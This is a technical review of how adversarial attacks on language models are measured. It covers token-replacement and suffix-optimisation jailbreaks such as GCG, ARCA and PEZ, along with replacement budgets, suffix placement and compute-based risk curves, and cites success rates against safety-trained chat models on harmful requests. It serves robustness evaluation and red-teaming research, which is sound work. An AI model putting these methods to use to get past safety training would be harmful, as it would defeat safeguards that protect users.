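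### What rounding loses

Attacks that optimise a blend of tokens can move in small steps, so the gradient stays accurate during the search. But they make a large jump at the end, when they turn the blend back into tokens.

Rounding can miss the best token even if the optimisation is perfect, as the four candidates show. With the curved loss above, the blend that raises the loss most has about 72% of its weight on B and 28% on D. It raises the loss by 1.61, more than any real token does. Rounding to the token with the largest weight gives B, which raises the loss by 1.2. The best token is A, which raises it by 1.4 but has no weight in the blend. Running the optimisation for longer would not help, because it has already found the best blend.

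With 20 positions, the attack has to round 20 blends to single tokens. The blends were optimized together, so rounding one changes the context for the other 19. The relaxed attacks described earlier therefore check real texts during the search or push the weights toward single tokens. These measures narrow the gap between blend and text, but an attack may still fail because it found an effective blend with no equally effective text nearby, even though an effective text existed elsewhere.

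### Tests where the answer is known

One can measure how often a search misses by running it on inputs already known to have a successful attack. For small problems, brute force can find such attacks. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained small classifiers to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key, but a sentence could still have as many as 1,436,026 permitted versions. They ran HotFlip on the test sentences, then ran the classifiers on every permitted version.

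| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data. Verifiable training instead lowers an upper bound on the loss for all permitted texts. When tested with HotFlip, the adversarially trained classifier appeared slightly more robust than the verifiably trained one. When tested with exhaustive search, the adversarially trained classifier was 47 points behind.

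The share of breakable sentences that HotFlip missed also differed between classifiers. For the ordinary classifier, exhaustive search overturned correct answers on 69.5% of all sentences and HotFlip on 43.3%, so HotFlip missed about 38% of the breakable sentences. For the adversarially trained classifier, the figures were 53.2% and 4.1%, so it missed about 92%. An evaluator therefore can't use an attack's miss rate on one model to correct another model's score, especially if the second model was trained against that attack.

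The gap between HotFlip and exhaustive search results is not always large. In the same study, Huang and colleagues tested word-level classifiers with synonym replacements, where no sentence had more than 5,136 permitted versions. The adversarially trained classifier scored 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under exhaustive search. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) reports one model with 68.1% under HotFlip and 55.1% under exhaustive search, and another with 86.4% under both. HotFlip scores were close to the exhaustive search results for some of these models and far from them for others, and it was not possible to tell which from the HotFlip scores alone.

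### The 2023 test on a language model

Exhaustive search isn't feasible for a block of 20 free tokens, but a test of an attack needs only one known solution per problem. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues built such a test for language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023). The paper appeared a month before GCG, so its success rates are out of date, but the design is still useful.

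They first ran two attacks, GBDA and ARCA, against chat models, using up to 30 free tokens to try to make the model produce a toxic word or phrase. ARCA is a token-replacement attack that they considered stronger than HotFlip and universal triggers. It succeeded in up to 84% of cases against GPT-2, which had no safety training, but in at most 8% against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid such output. GBDA reached at most 1% against Vicuna. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would work.

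To separate these explanations, they built problems with guaranteed solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, placed many different blocks of tokens in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. If there were too many possible blocks to try them all, they sampled a million. Some passages nearly always lead to the same next token, as when a passage ending in "Barack" is followed by "Obama". But if the block opens a square bracket, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. The target for each problem was a rare output of this kind, with a probability of one in a million.

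The attack then had to search the same space as the brute-force run for a block that produced the target. Any working block counted, including one that brute force had not found. Carlini and colleagues averaged the results over eight sets of problems, which differed in how many tokens the attack controlled (2, 5, 10 or 20) and how many output tokens it had to force. They also repeated the test with up to ten times as many free tokens as brute force had needed.

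| Free tokens, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Every problem had a solution, so each failure in the table means that the attack did not find a solution that existed. With the original number of tokens, ARCA failed on about 89% of the problems and GBDA on about 97%. If one block in a million works, a random sample of a million blocks has about a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Random guessing with that many tries would therefore have succeeded more often than either attack, though it might have taken far more computation.

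These miss rates would not be typical of an ordinary robustness test, because Carlini and colleagues chose the targets for their rarity and the attack had to influence the output from a distance, across a fixed passage. They used only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation. The test did establish that the failures against Vicuna were weak evidence of robustness, since the same attacks also failed when a solution certainly existed.

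Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, partly because of an experiment on models that accept images as well as text. By adjusting the pixels of an image, they produced toxic output every time on all the models they tested. Pixels can vary almost continuously, so the attack did not have to round its result to discrete tokens. The experiment showed that some inputs to the language model led to toxic output, but not whether any text could have the same effect.

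### What GCG changed

Weeks later, in July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, with a separate search for each. The earlier attacks had a different target and a different definition of success, so the 99% and 8% success rates don't measure quite the same thing. But the weakness of the earlier attacks clearly explains why Vicuna had appeared robust in June.

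The same paper compares search methods more fairly on a harder task, making the model output an exact string. Every method used 20 free tokens and 500 steps. PEZ and GBDA, which both optimise a continuous version of the text and then convert it back to tokens, were each run from 16 random starts per string.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
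| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% |

An evaluator with only GBDA and PEZ would have recorded both models as perfectly robust. GCG's search differs from AutoPrompt's only in considering token replacements at all positions instead of one, and this change raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 3% to 57%.

### Random search as a baseline

A search without gradients can show when a guided search is failing for trivial reasons. Howe and colleagues included one, called RandomToken, in their study of classifiers. RandomToken appends ten tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and runs the classifier. If the answer is still right, it redraws all ten tokens, and it repeats this until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the search budget runs out.

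RandomToken had 1,280 tries per input. GCG measured 128 candidates per step and ran for ten steps on three of the tasks and two steps on the other three, for totals of 1,280 and 256 candidates. RandomToken therefore tested at least as many suffixes as GCG on every task. If RandomToken breaks an input that GCG could not, GCG failed on that input because its search missed a suffix that works.

Comparing RandomToken with GCG can't show how much the gradient contributes. RandomToken doesn't use the gradient, but it also starts over after each try, while GCG builds on the best suffix it measured at the previous step.

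A failed random search, unlike a failed GCG run, gives an upper bound on the share of suffixes that succeed. If 1,280 suffixes drawn at random all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.23% of all possible suffixes succeed. That still allows for more than $10^{44}$ successful suffixes of ten tokens, because a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $10^{47}$ possible ones.

### Searches are still improving

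Three years after GCG, attacks show little sign of having reached their limit. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attack methods designed by AI agents achieved success rates of up to 80% in a test where published methods stayed below 50% with the same compute. All the methods targeted the same model, so an evaluation that used any one of the published methods would have counted at least three in ten requests as safe even though another method could have found a working suffix. Howe and colleagues similarly warn that an adversarially trained model that resists today's best attacks may still fail once attackers can run their searches for more iterations.

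## How the number of replaced tokens changes the result

As the position budget $r$ grows, an attack may replace more tokens and the model has more ways to fail, so robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. The search also becomes harder, because the number of permitted texts grows much faster than any realistic computing budget. A high score at large $r$ is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

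### How fast the permitted texts multiply

For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, the number of texts with exactly $k$ replacements is

$$\binom{n}{k}(V-1)^k.$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose $k$ positions, and the second counts the ways to fill them with other tokens. The table gives the results for 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Its last column shows how much of each set an attack could cover with 256,000 loss measurements, the number in a full GCG run with the usual settings.

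| Replacements | Ways to choose positions | Texts | Share covered by 256,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 × 10⁶ | 5% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1 in 48 million |
| 5 | 75 million | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 1 in 10²⁶ |

GCG instead searches over suffixes whose tokens it can choose freely. With the same vocabulary, a 20-token suffix has about $10^{94}$ possible values. An attack that could change any 20 of the 100 tokens in the text would have far more versions to search, about $5 \times 10^{114}$.

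Most of the growth comes from the size of the vocabulary. Going from one replacement to two multiplies the number of possible texts by about 2.5 million, a factor of 50 from choosing a second position and 50,000 from choosing its token. If each position had only five permitted synonyms, there would be 500 texts with one replacement, 123,750 with two and $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ with five. With that limit, a computer can check every text with one or two replacements.

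### Exact results for up to four replacements

Yang and colleagues did this on 200 sampled texts from each of three tasks, using short lists of synonyms. In two tasks, the model judges whether a text is favourable, where the text is a sentence from a film review in one task and a whole review in the other. In the third, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, and they changed only the second. They tested BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text both forwards and backwards. The table gives the share of texts for which no permitted version made the model fail.

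| Task (average length) | Model | 1 replacement | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (8 words) | BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| | BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Review sentences (20 words) | BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| | BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Whole reviews (215 words) | BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |
| | BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |

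These figures are exact for the texts and synonym lists tested, unlike accuracy under attack. On review sentences, the same model scores 80% when the test allows one replacement and 32.5% when it allows four. A score is therefore almost meaningless without the number of replacements allowed, even when the search misses nothing. All the figures would presumably be lower if the attack could use any token instead of only synonyms.

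### Counts and percentages

BERT withstands one replacement on 87% of whole reviews but only 29% of sentence pairs. These rates are not directly comparable as measures of robustness, because one word is an eighth of an average sentence in the pairs but less than half a percent of an average review.

The ranking reverses when replacements are measured as a percentage of the words in the text. Yang and colleagues also ran an attack designed to use few replacements. When it succeeded against BERT, it had changed an average of 15.1% of the words in the sentence pairs (roughly 1.2 words), 11.8% in the review sentences (about 2.4 words) and 2.9% in the whole reviews (about 4.5 words).

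A percentage is the better measure for damage that accumulates with the length of the text, such as typing or scanning errors. A count is better for an attacker who can make only a few changes, and it is the natural measure for a free suffix, whose length doesn't depend on the prompt.

Percentage limits also cause problems on very short and very long texts. HotFlip's limit of 10% of characters permits 20 changes in a 200-character story, but a limit of 10% of words would permit none in an eight-word sentence. In a 1,000-token text, a 10% limit permits 100 replacements, which gives more than $10^{600}$ possible texts, compared with about $10^{60}$ for a 100-token text. With the same computing budget, an attack will search the possible changes to the longer text much less thoroughly, which may be part of the reason a model appears robust on long texts.

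### Defences that swap places

Plotting accuracy against the number of replacements gives a curve, and the curves of two models can cross. Suppose two defences, A and B, have these invented accuracies:

| Replacements allowed | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90% | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Defence B | 80% | 74% | 60% | 40% |

A is ahead by 6 points with three replacements, but B is ahead by 30 with ten. If both accuracies fall at a constant rate between three and ten, the curves cross just after four replacements. An evaluator who tested only at three would choose A without knowing that B does better at ten.

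Real defences of image classifiers can also change rank as the attack budget grows. For images, the budget is usually the largest change allowed to any pixel, often written as a fraction of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared four methods of training a classifier of small photographs to be robust. At a budget of 1/255, adversarial training was the best of the four, with 62% accuracy under attack, against 57% for a method that trains on a robust loss. At 4/255, adversarial training had 32% and the robust-loss method had 43%. At 8/255, they had 8% and 27%, and adversarial training was the worst of the four by one percentage point.

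Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the number of replaced tokens, because some inputs take more replacements than others to make a model fail. Suppose half of one model's inputs fail after a single replacement and the rest only after 20, while all of another model's inputs fail after exactly five. With three replacements, the first model's accuracy is 50% and the second's is 100%. With five, the first model's is still 50%, but the second's is 0%. Risse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given any two non-overlapping sets of attack budgets (limits on how much an attack may change an input), one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

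Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, had already proposed reporting the whole curve instead of one point on it. But Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. They also found curves that changed slope near the budget used in training, which could mean that the training had moved failures just beyond that budget. Defence A's drop from 80% to 30% between three and ten replacements would be a reason to check for the same problem.

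The curves do not always cross. In the exact results above, BERT leads at every budget on both kinds of review text, and the BiLSTM leads at every budget on sentence pairs. But those results stop at three or four replacements, and the curves in the invented example cross just after four, so the measured curves might also cross at larger budgets.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that tends to get looser as $r$ grows, so B's 40% at 30 replacements may partly reflect failures that the search missed. The measured value can even rise with $r$ if separate runs at three and ten replacements happen to find more failures at three. True robust accuracy cannot rise, because every text within three replacements of the original is also within ten. An evaluator can therefore count each successful attack at a small budget as a success at all larger budgets.

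### The minimum number of replacements to failure

Each input has a smallest number of replacements that makes the model fail,

$$m(x) = \min\{\|x'-x\|_0 : f(x') \neq y\},$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted texts and $y$ is the right answer. The minimum is 0 if the model already gets the original wrong, and infinite if no permitted text makes it fail. Robust accuracy at $r$ is the share of inputs with $m(x) > r$, so a full curve of accuracy against $r$ contains the whole distribution of these minimums.

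An attack that succeeds with seven replacements shows only that the minimum needed is at most seven. Yang and colleagues ran three attacks with the same candidate words on the same 1,000 film reviews. When they succeeded against BERT, the three attacks changed an average of 2.9%, 4.3% and 8.5% of the words. The attack with the lowest average needed fewer replacements than both of the others on 498 reviews. The averages cover somewhat different sets of reviews, because the attacks did not all succeed on the same ones. Even so, an evaluator who had only the weakest attack would clearly have concluded that making BERT fail took many more replacements than it did.

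Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, measured the distribution of the number of token replacements needed to change a model's prediction. The models read program code and predict whether a test should expect an error. The researchers used gradients to rank the tokens by influence on the prediction, then replaced them with a generic placeholder, one at a time from the top of the ranking, until the prediction changed or they had replaced 30.

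For a model with 110 million parameters, up to 30 replacements were enough to change 77.4% of nearly 20,000 correct predictions. These predictions took a median of 11 replacements and a mean of 12.4, but both figures exclude the 22.6% that did not change within 30 replacements. Only about 39% of all the predictions had changed by the eleventh replacement. The mean for all of them would be at least 16, since each unchanged prediction would have needed more than 30 replacements.

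When Hossain and colleagues ranked tokens by their influence at a middle layer of the model instead of at the input, the median number of replacements needed to change a prediction fell from 11 to 4, and only 3.1% of the predictions stayed the same after all 30 replacements. Even these counts are probably well above the true minimums, because they used the same placeholder every time instead of searching for replacements that would cause an error.

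A second model, with seven billion parameters, kept almost all its predictions under the 30-token limit. With a limit of 500 tokens, 92.9% of its predictions changed, with a median of 198 replacements, or about 90% of the replaceable tokens. The smaller model's median, with the same kind of middle-layer ranking, was 2.4% of the tokens, so text length does not explain the difference. But once placeholders replace 90% of the code, too little may remain to determine the right answer, so a changed prediction is hardly evidence of a fault.

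The average number of replacements over successful attacks can also fall when a model becomes more robust. Suppose that, of ten inputs, eight first fail at 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 12 replacements, and two don't fail within a limit of 20. The average for the eight failures is 4.4. If a defence stops the inputs that failed at 5, 8 and 12 from failing within the limit and doesn't affect the others, the average for the remaining five failures is 2.

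*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) reports the percentage of words replaced alongside the success rate, as is common in text robustness research, and treats a higher percentage as a sign of robustness. In the invented example, the success rate would fall from 80% to 50%, which suggests more robustness, but the number of replacements would also fall, which suggests less. A reader with both figures would at least see the conflict. The full distribution of replacement counts, with the share of texts on which the model never failed and the limit at which the attack stopped, would show what had happened.

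### Chosen replacements against random ones

Replacing many tokens damages a text whatever the new tokens are. Chan and colleagues separated this damage from the effect of the gradient. They ran their HotFlip-style attack on 300 Wikipedia passages of at least 128 tokens, with a limit of 5% or 30% of the positions (6 or 38 in a 128-token passage). As a control, they put random tokens at the same positions the attack had changed.

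The effect of the replacements was measured by the loss on the changed passage and by output divergence, which is how much the model's own continuation changed. Output divergence is the number of edits needed to turn the continuation of the original passage into that of the changed one, divided by the length of the longer continuation. A value of 0 means the two continuations are identical. Each cell in the table gives the result for the attack, then for the random control.

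| Model | Loss, 5% | Loss, 30% | Output divergence, 5% | Output divergence, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 / 4.81 | 11.03 / 8.52 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 / 4.54 | 9.87 / 8.41 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 / 4.38 | 10.68 / 8.35 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 / 4.29 | 10.34 / 8.29 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 / 4.22 | 10.09 / 8.87 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
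| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 / 3.92 | 9.80 / 8.61 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.57 |

The attack beat the control in every comparison, so using gradients to choose tokens makes the attack stronger. As more tokens are replaced, the gap in loss between the attack and the control widens in all six models, from 0.57 to 2.51 in GPT-2. The gap in output divergence, however, stays at 0.07 in GPT-2 and narrows to between 0.03 and 0.05 in the other five.

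Even for the loss, the ratio of the attack's effect to the control's stays fairly constant. GPT-2's loss on the original passages is 3.92. Replacing 5% of the tokens raises the loss by 1.46 with the attack and 0.89 with the control, a ratio of 1.6. At 30%, the increases are 7.11 and 4.60, a ratio of 1.5. The gap widens mostly because more tokens are replaced, and each replacement does some damage even in the control.

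The two measures probably disagree partly because the loss averages over every token in the changed passage, including the replacements. An attack can raise the loss by inserting tokens to which the model assigns extremely low probability, whether or not they affect what it generates next. A ceiling on output divergence is a less convincing explanation. Output divergence cannot exceed 1, but corrupting half the characters at random brought GPT-2 to 0.93, well above any value in the table.

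The number of replacements had a larger effect than the choice of tokens. Random tokens at the 30% limit raised GPT-2's loss much further than chosen tokens at 5%. But well-chosen tokens can make up for fewer replacements. In a separate test, replacing about half of the tokens at random gave GPT-2 a loss of 10.24, less than the attack reached by replacing at most 30%. The output divergence was slightly higher with random replacement, at 0.67 compared with 0.64 for the attack.

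Because the positions were random, the experiment tests only the choice of token. An attack that also chose the positions would probably do more damage with the same number of replacements.

Even with the same 30% limit on replaced positions, an attack's strength depends on the size of its shortlist. In the comparison of shortlists described earlier, which used this limit, each extra candidate added about 0.22 to GPT-2's loss between one and five candidates, but only 0.01 between 50 and 100. The loss was 2.74 higher with 100 candidates than with one, a larger difference than the 2.51 between the main attack and its control. With one candidate, the attack reached a loss of 8.91, only slightly above the control's 8.52, although it may also have changed fewer positions, because it rejects any replacement that doesn't raise the loss.

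### How many tokens it takes to force an output

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how many input tokens an attacker must control in a targeted attack to make the model produce a given output. This is an early result on a very small model, Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The input was 40 random tokens, and the target was one, two or four random tokens that the model had to produce exactly.

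The search started at the first input token, tried every token in the vocabulary of about 50,000, kept the best one and moved to the next position. It used no gradients. Fort then estimated how many positions the search needed to succeed half of the time.

| Output tokens to force | Input tokens needed | Input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 8.4 |

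The paper reports a weighted average of about eight input tokens per output token, but forcing a single output token took almost 12.

Far fewer than 11.7 replaced tokens might be enough. Two free tokens allow about 2.5 billion inputs, and there are only 50,000 possible next tokens. If the inputs were spread evenly over the outputs, two replacements could reach nearly every target. The search may have needed more because most tokens are almost never the model's top choice, or because it missed combinations, since it set each position only once. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, so 11.7 is best read as an upper limit on the number a better search would need for the same success rate.

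Fort also used gradient descent to attack the embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. Controlling the embedding at one position was enough to dictate about 24 output tokens, so the restriction to real tokens evidently limits an attacker severely.

### Longer suffixes

An attack that makes a chat model comply using 20 free tokens may not need all 20. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mask-GCG* on 50 harmful requests and three chat models. During the search, they learned a weight for each suffix token and removed tokens with low weights, restoring them if the loss rose.

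Removing unnecessary tokens shortened 20-token suffixes by an average of 4.1%, or less than one token, and 30-token suffixes by 7.5%, or just over two tokens. The largest reduction was from 30 tokens to 18. The average success rate at 20 tokens was 77% with or without removal, while at 30 tokens it was 81% without removal and 78% with it. These differences are within the margin of error. The stated length of a suffix therefore slightly overstates the number of tokens that matter. The experiment started from full-length suffixes, so it doesn't show how short a working suffix could be.

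Lengthening the suffix from 20 tokens to 30 raised plain GCG's success by only four points in the same experiment. When one suffix has to work on many inputs, a longer one can do worse. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) optimised a single suffix on a set of training inputs and tested it on new ones. Lengthening the suffix from 20 tokens lowered its success on the new inputs to 64.1% at 25 tokens and 45.5% at 30. The paper suggests that the longer suffixes fitted the training inputs too closely. This is compatible with the rule that robust accuracy cannot rise with $r$, because that rule applies to the best attack on each input, while a score on new inputs measures how well a suffix generalises.

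For a defended model, the result also depends on the suffix length used in training. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) relates a model's robustness to the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the suffix length in the attack and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the suffix length in adversarial training. By this measure, doubling the training length offsets a fourfold increase in the test length. A 20-token suffix may therefore be a much harder test for a model trained on 5-token suffixes than for one trained on 50-token suffixes.

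### Where the tokens go

GCG normally puts its tokens after the prompt. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, compared this with putting them before the prompt, using 100 harmful requests and five chat models. They tested each block of tokens in the position they had optimised it for. In a second analysis, they also tested it at the other end of the prompt and counted the attack as successful if either position worked.

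| Model | Optimised before the prompt | Same block, either place | Optimised after the prompt | Same block, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Qwen2.5 fails more often when the replaced tokens come first, while Mistral fails more often when they come last. Placement can also change how models compare. Llama-2's failure rate is only 5 points lower than Qwen2.5's when the tokens come last (40% against 45%), but 25 points lower when they come first.

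Vicuna looks more vulnerable than the other model when the tokens are placed last, with the attack succeeding on 91% of requests against 83%. If success with either placement counts, the other model's rate rises to 99%, two points above Vicuna's, but with 100 requests that difference is too small to mean much. Counting either placement also gives the attack a second try, so part of the increase would occur even if placement made no systematic difference, but the rise from 83% to 99% is harder to dismiss. An evaluator who tested only the original placement would have counted 16 more requests as safe, although moving the same tokens was enough to make the model comply.

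### Changed tokens that do little harm

The number of replaced tokens doesn't measure how different the new tokens are from the old ones. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. The paper describes an attack on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical scans. The model's image encoder, MedITok, converts a scan into tokens from a fixed list, and the attack makes small changes to the pixels to change those tokens.

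Two versions of the attack each changed nearly 100% of the tokens but had very different effects on the model's answers. When the attack stopped pushing on each token as soon as it had changed, 98% of the answers remained correct. When it kept pushing, the image's internal representation moved roughly twice as far, and only 1% of the answers remained correct. In one of these cases, the model described advanced eye disease in a healthy retina. Random pixel noise of the same maximum size changed 75% of the tokens and did no harm.

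The experiment covered one model and only 20 images from each of three collections. Text tokens also differ from image tokens, because the neighbours of an image token in the list can represent almost the same patch of picture, while many text tokens have no close equivalent. But for text, too, the L0 distance ignores how much each replacement changes the meaning. For example, it is larger when "film" is replaced with "movie" in ten places than when "very" is replaced with "not" once.

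## How the computing budget changes the result

An attack's success rate depends on how many tokens it may replace and how much computation it may use. Evaluators often report computation as a number of queries, but two attacks that make the same number of queries can need very different amounts of computation.

### The cost of one step

Nearly all of a model's computation consists of additions and multiplications, each of which counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). In a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass takes about twice as many.

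Ehghaghi and colleagues use these rules to estimate the cost of one GCG step:

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J.$$

Here $N_M$ is the size of the target model and $N_J$ is the size of the judge, a second model that decides whether the target's response is harmful. The first term covers the search, which takes 128 forward passes to measure the candidates and the equivalent of three more for the gradient, all over the $L_{\text{opt}}$ tokens of the prompt and suffix. The other terms cover the $L_{\text{gen}}$ tokens of the target's response and the $L_J$ tokens that the judge reads.

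An attack that puts the request into a ready-made template uses no compute for search. The table compares it with a search-based attack, assuming an 8B judge (eight billion parameters) and lengths near the middle of the paper's ranges: 100 tokens for the search, 250 for the response and 2,000 for the judge. Compute is given in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs).

| | 0.5B target | 7B target |
|---|---|---|
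| Search | 13.1 | 183.4 |
| Response | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Judge | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| One GCG step | 45.4 | 218.9 |
| One template attempt | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Each GCG step and each template attempt counts as one query because each ends with one response from the target. But for the 7B model, a GCG step takes six times as much computation as a template attempt, or 53 times as much excluding the judge's computation.

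### Dividing a fixed budget

Over a whole attack on one input, the search costs about

$$C \approx R\,T\,(B+3)\cdot 2NL,$$

where $R$ is the number of runs, $T$ the steps in each run and $B$ the candidates per step. With GCG's default settings, a 7B model and 100 tokens, this comes to $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. Ten runs of 50 steps would cost the same. So, very nearly, would one run of 2,000 steps with 128 candidates each. These are quite different searches, so a total in FLOPs doesn't fully describe an attack either.

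The formula also depends on length, so 500 steps on a 1,000-token prompt take ten times as much computation as 500 steps on a 100-token prompt. In practice, software can store the computations for the text before the suffix and reuse them for every candidate. It can't do this when the replaceable tokens come first. Howe and colleagues used only one random seed for their attack at the front of the prompt because it took so much more computation.

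Whether several short runs beat one long one depends on how quickly a run tends to succeed. Suppose a 500-step run succeeds 30% of the time. If a 50-step run succeeds 8% of the time, ten independent short runs have a 57% chance of at least one success and are the better choice. If a 50-step run succeeds only 3% of the time, that chance falls to 26%, and the long run is slightly better. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Breadth Beats Depth* that several short GCG runs did better than one long run with the same total of 500 updates, but that adding more runs did not always help.

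An evaluator can also use part of the computing budget to sample more responses. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on another try. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats the attack as a problem of dividing a compute budget between search steps and sampled responses. A default GCG run generates a single response, which takes less than 0.01% of the run's FLOPs. Sampling 100 responses would therefore add less than 1% to the run's compute, and could show that some prompts that were refused the first time do succeed.

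### Plotting success against compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare different attacks by plotting success against computation. They run an attack on many requests for up to $\lambda$ steps each, stopping on a request as soon as the judge labels the attack a success. The risk $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by step $\lambda$. The compute $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average number of FLOPs spent per request by step $\lambda$, including requests on which the attack has not succeeded. The risk-compute curve plots $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ against $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ as $\lambda$ grows.

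Suppose each step costs 10 TFLOPs, and the attack succeeds on four requests at step 1, at step 2, at step 4 and never.

| Step limit | Requests that succeeded | Average compute (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 |

The compute to 50% success, written $C_{@0.5}$, is the average compute at the first step limit where at least half of the requests have succeeded:

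$$C_{@0.5} = \min_\lambda \{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}.$$

In the example, the attack needs an average of 17.5 TFLOPs per request to reach a 50% success rate. This figure is infinite if the attack never reaches 50% within the limit. Because only half of the requests have succeeded by then, the average compute per success is higher, at 35 TFLOPs.

Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute. This is the curve's average height, so attacks that succeed early score higher. In the example, if the curve starts from zero, the area is about 9.7 and the average efficiency is $9.7/27.5$, or 0.35. However, the published values are in risk per TFLOP, while the definition gives a value in units of risk. They appear to include a second division by the largest compute. For one model that GCG broke immediately, the curve's average height is 0.5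 and the total compute is 59.3 TFLOPs, and $0.5/59.3$ gives the published value of 0.0084.

### Ten models, three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this method to ten models in June 2026, with ten random seeds and at most ten steps per request. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, and JailBroken, which draws a template at random from a fixed set. An 8B model served as the judge. The main results cover HarmBench's 200 requests.

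The compute totals in the paper do not match its formula. For an 8B target and the lengths used above, a single template attempt should take 36 TFLOPs and a single GCG step 246. The published totals to reach 50% success on one such model are 9.2 TFLOPs for the template and 59.3 for GCG, and the appendix does not explain the difference. Both totals are about a quarter of the formula's values, possibly because the stated lengths are in characters, since an English token averages about four characters. The ratios between totals should hold either way, so the table gives compute to 50% success as a multiple of the smallest total, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

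| Model | GCG | Rewriting (PAIR) | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 7.2 (100%) | 1.4 (100%) | 1.1 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | never (31%) | never (42%) | 6.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 64 (52%) | 9.7 (75%) | 5.0 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 61 (54%) | 8.8 (79%) | 3.1 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.4 (99%) | 1.9 (99%) | 1 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21 (81%) | 4.1 (97%) | 1.6 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 (73%) | 4.7 (97%) | 2.8 (94%) |
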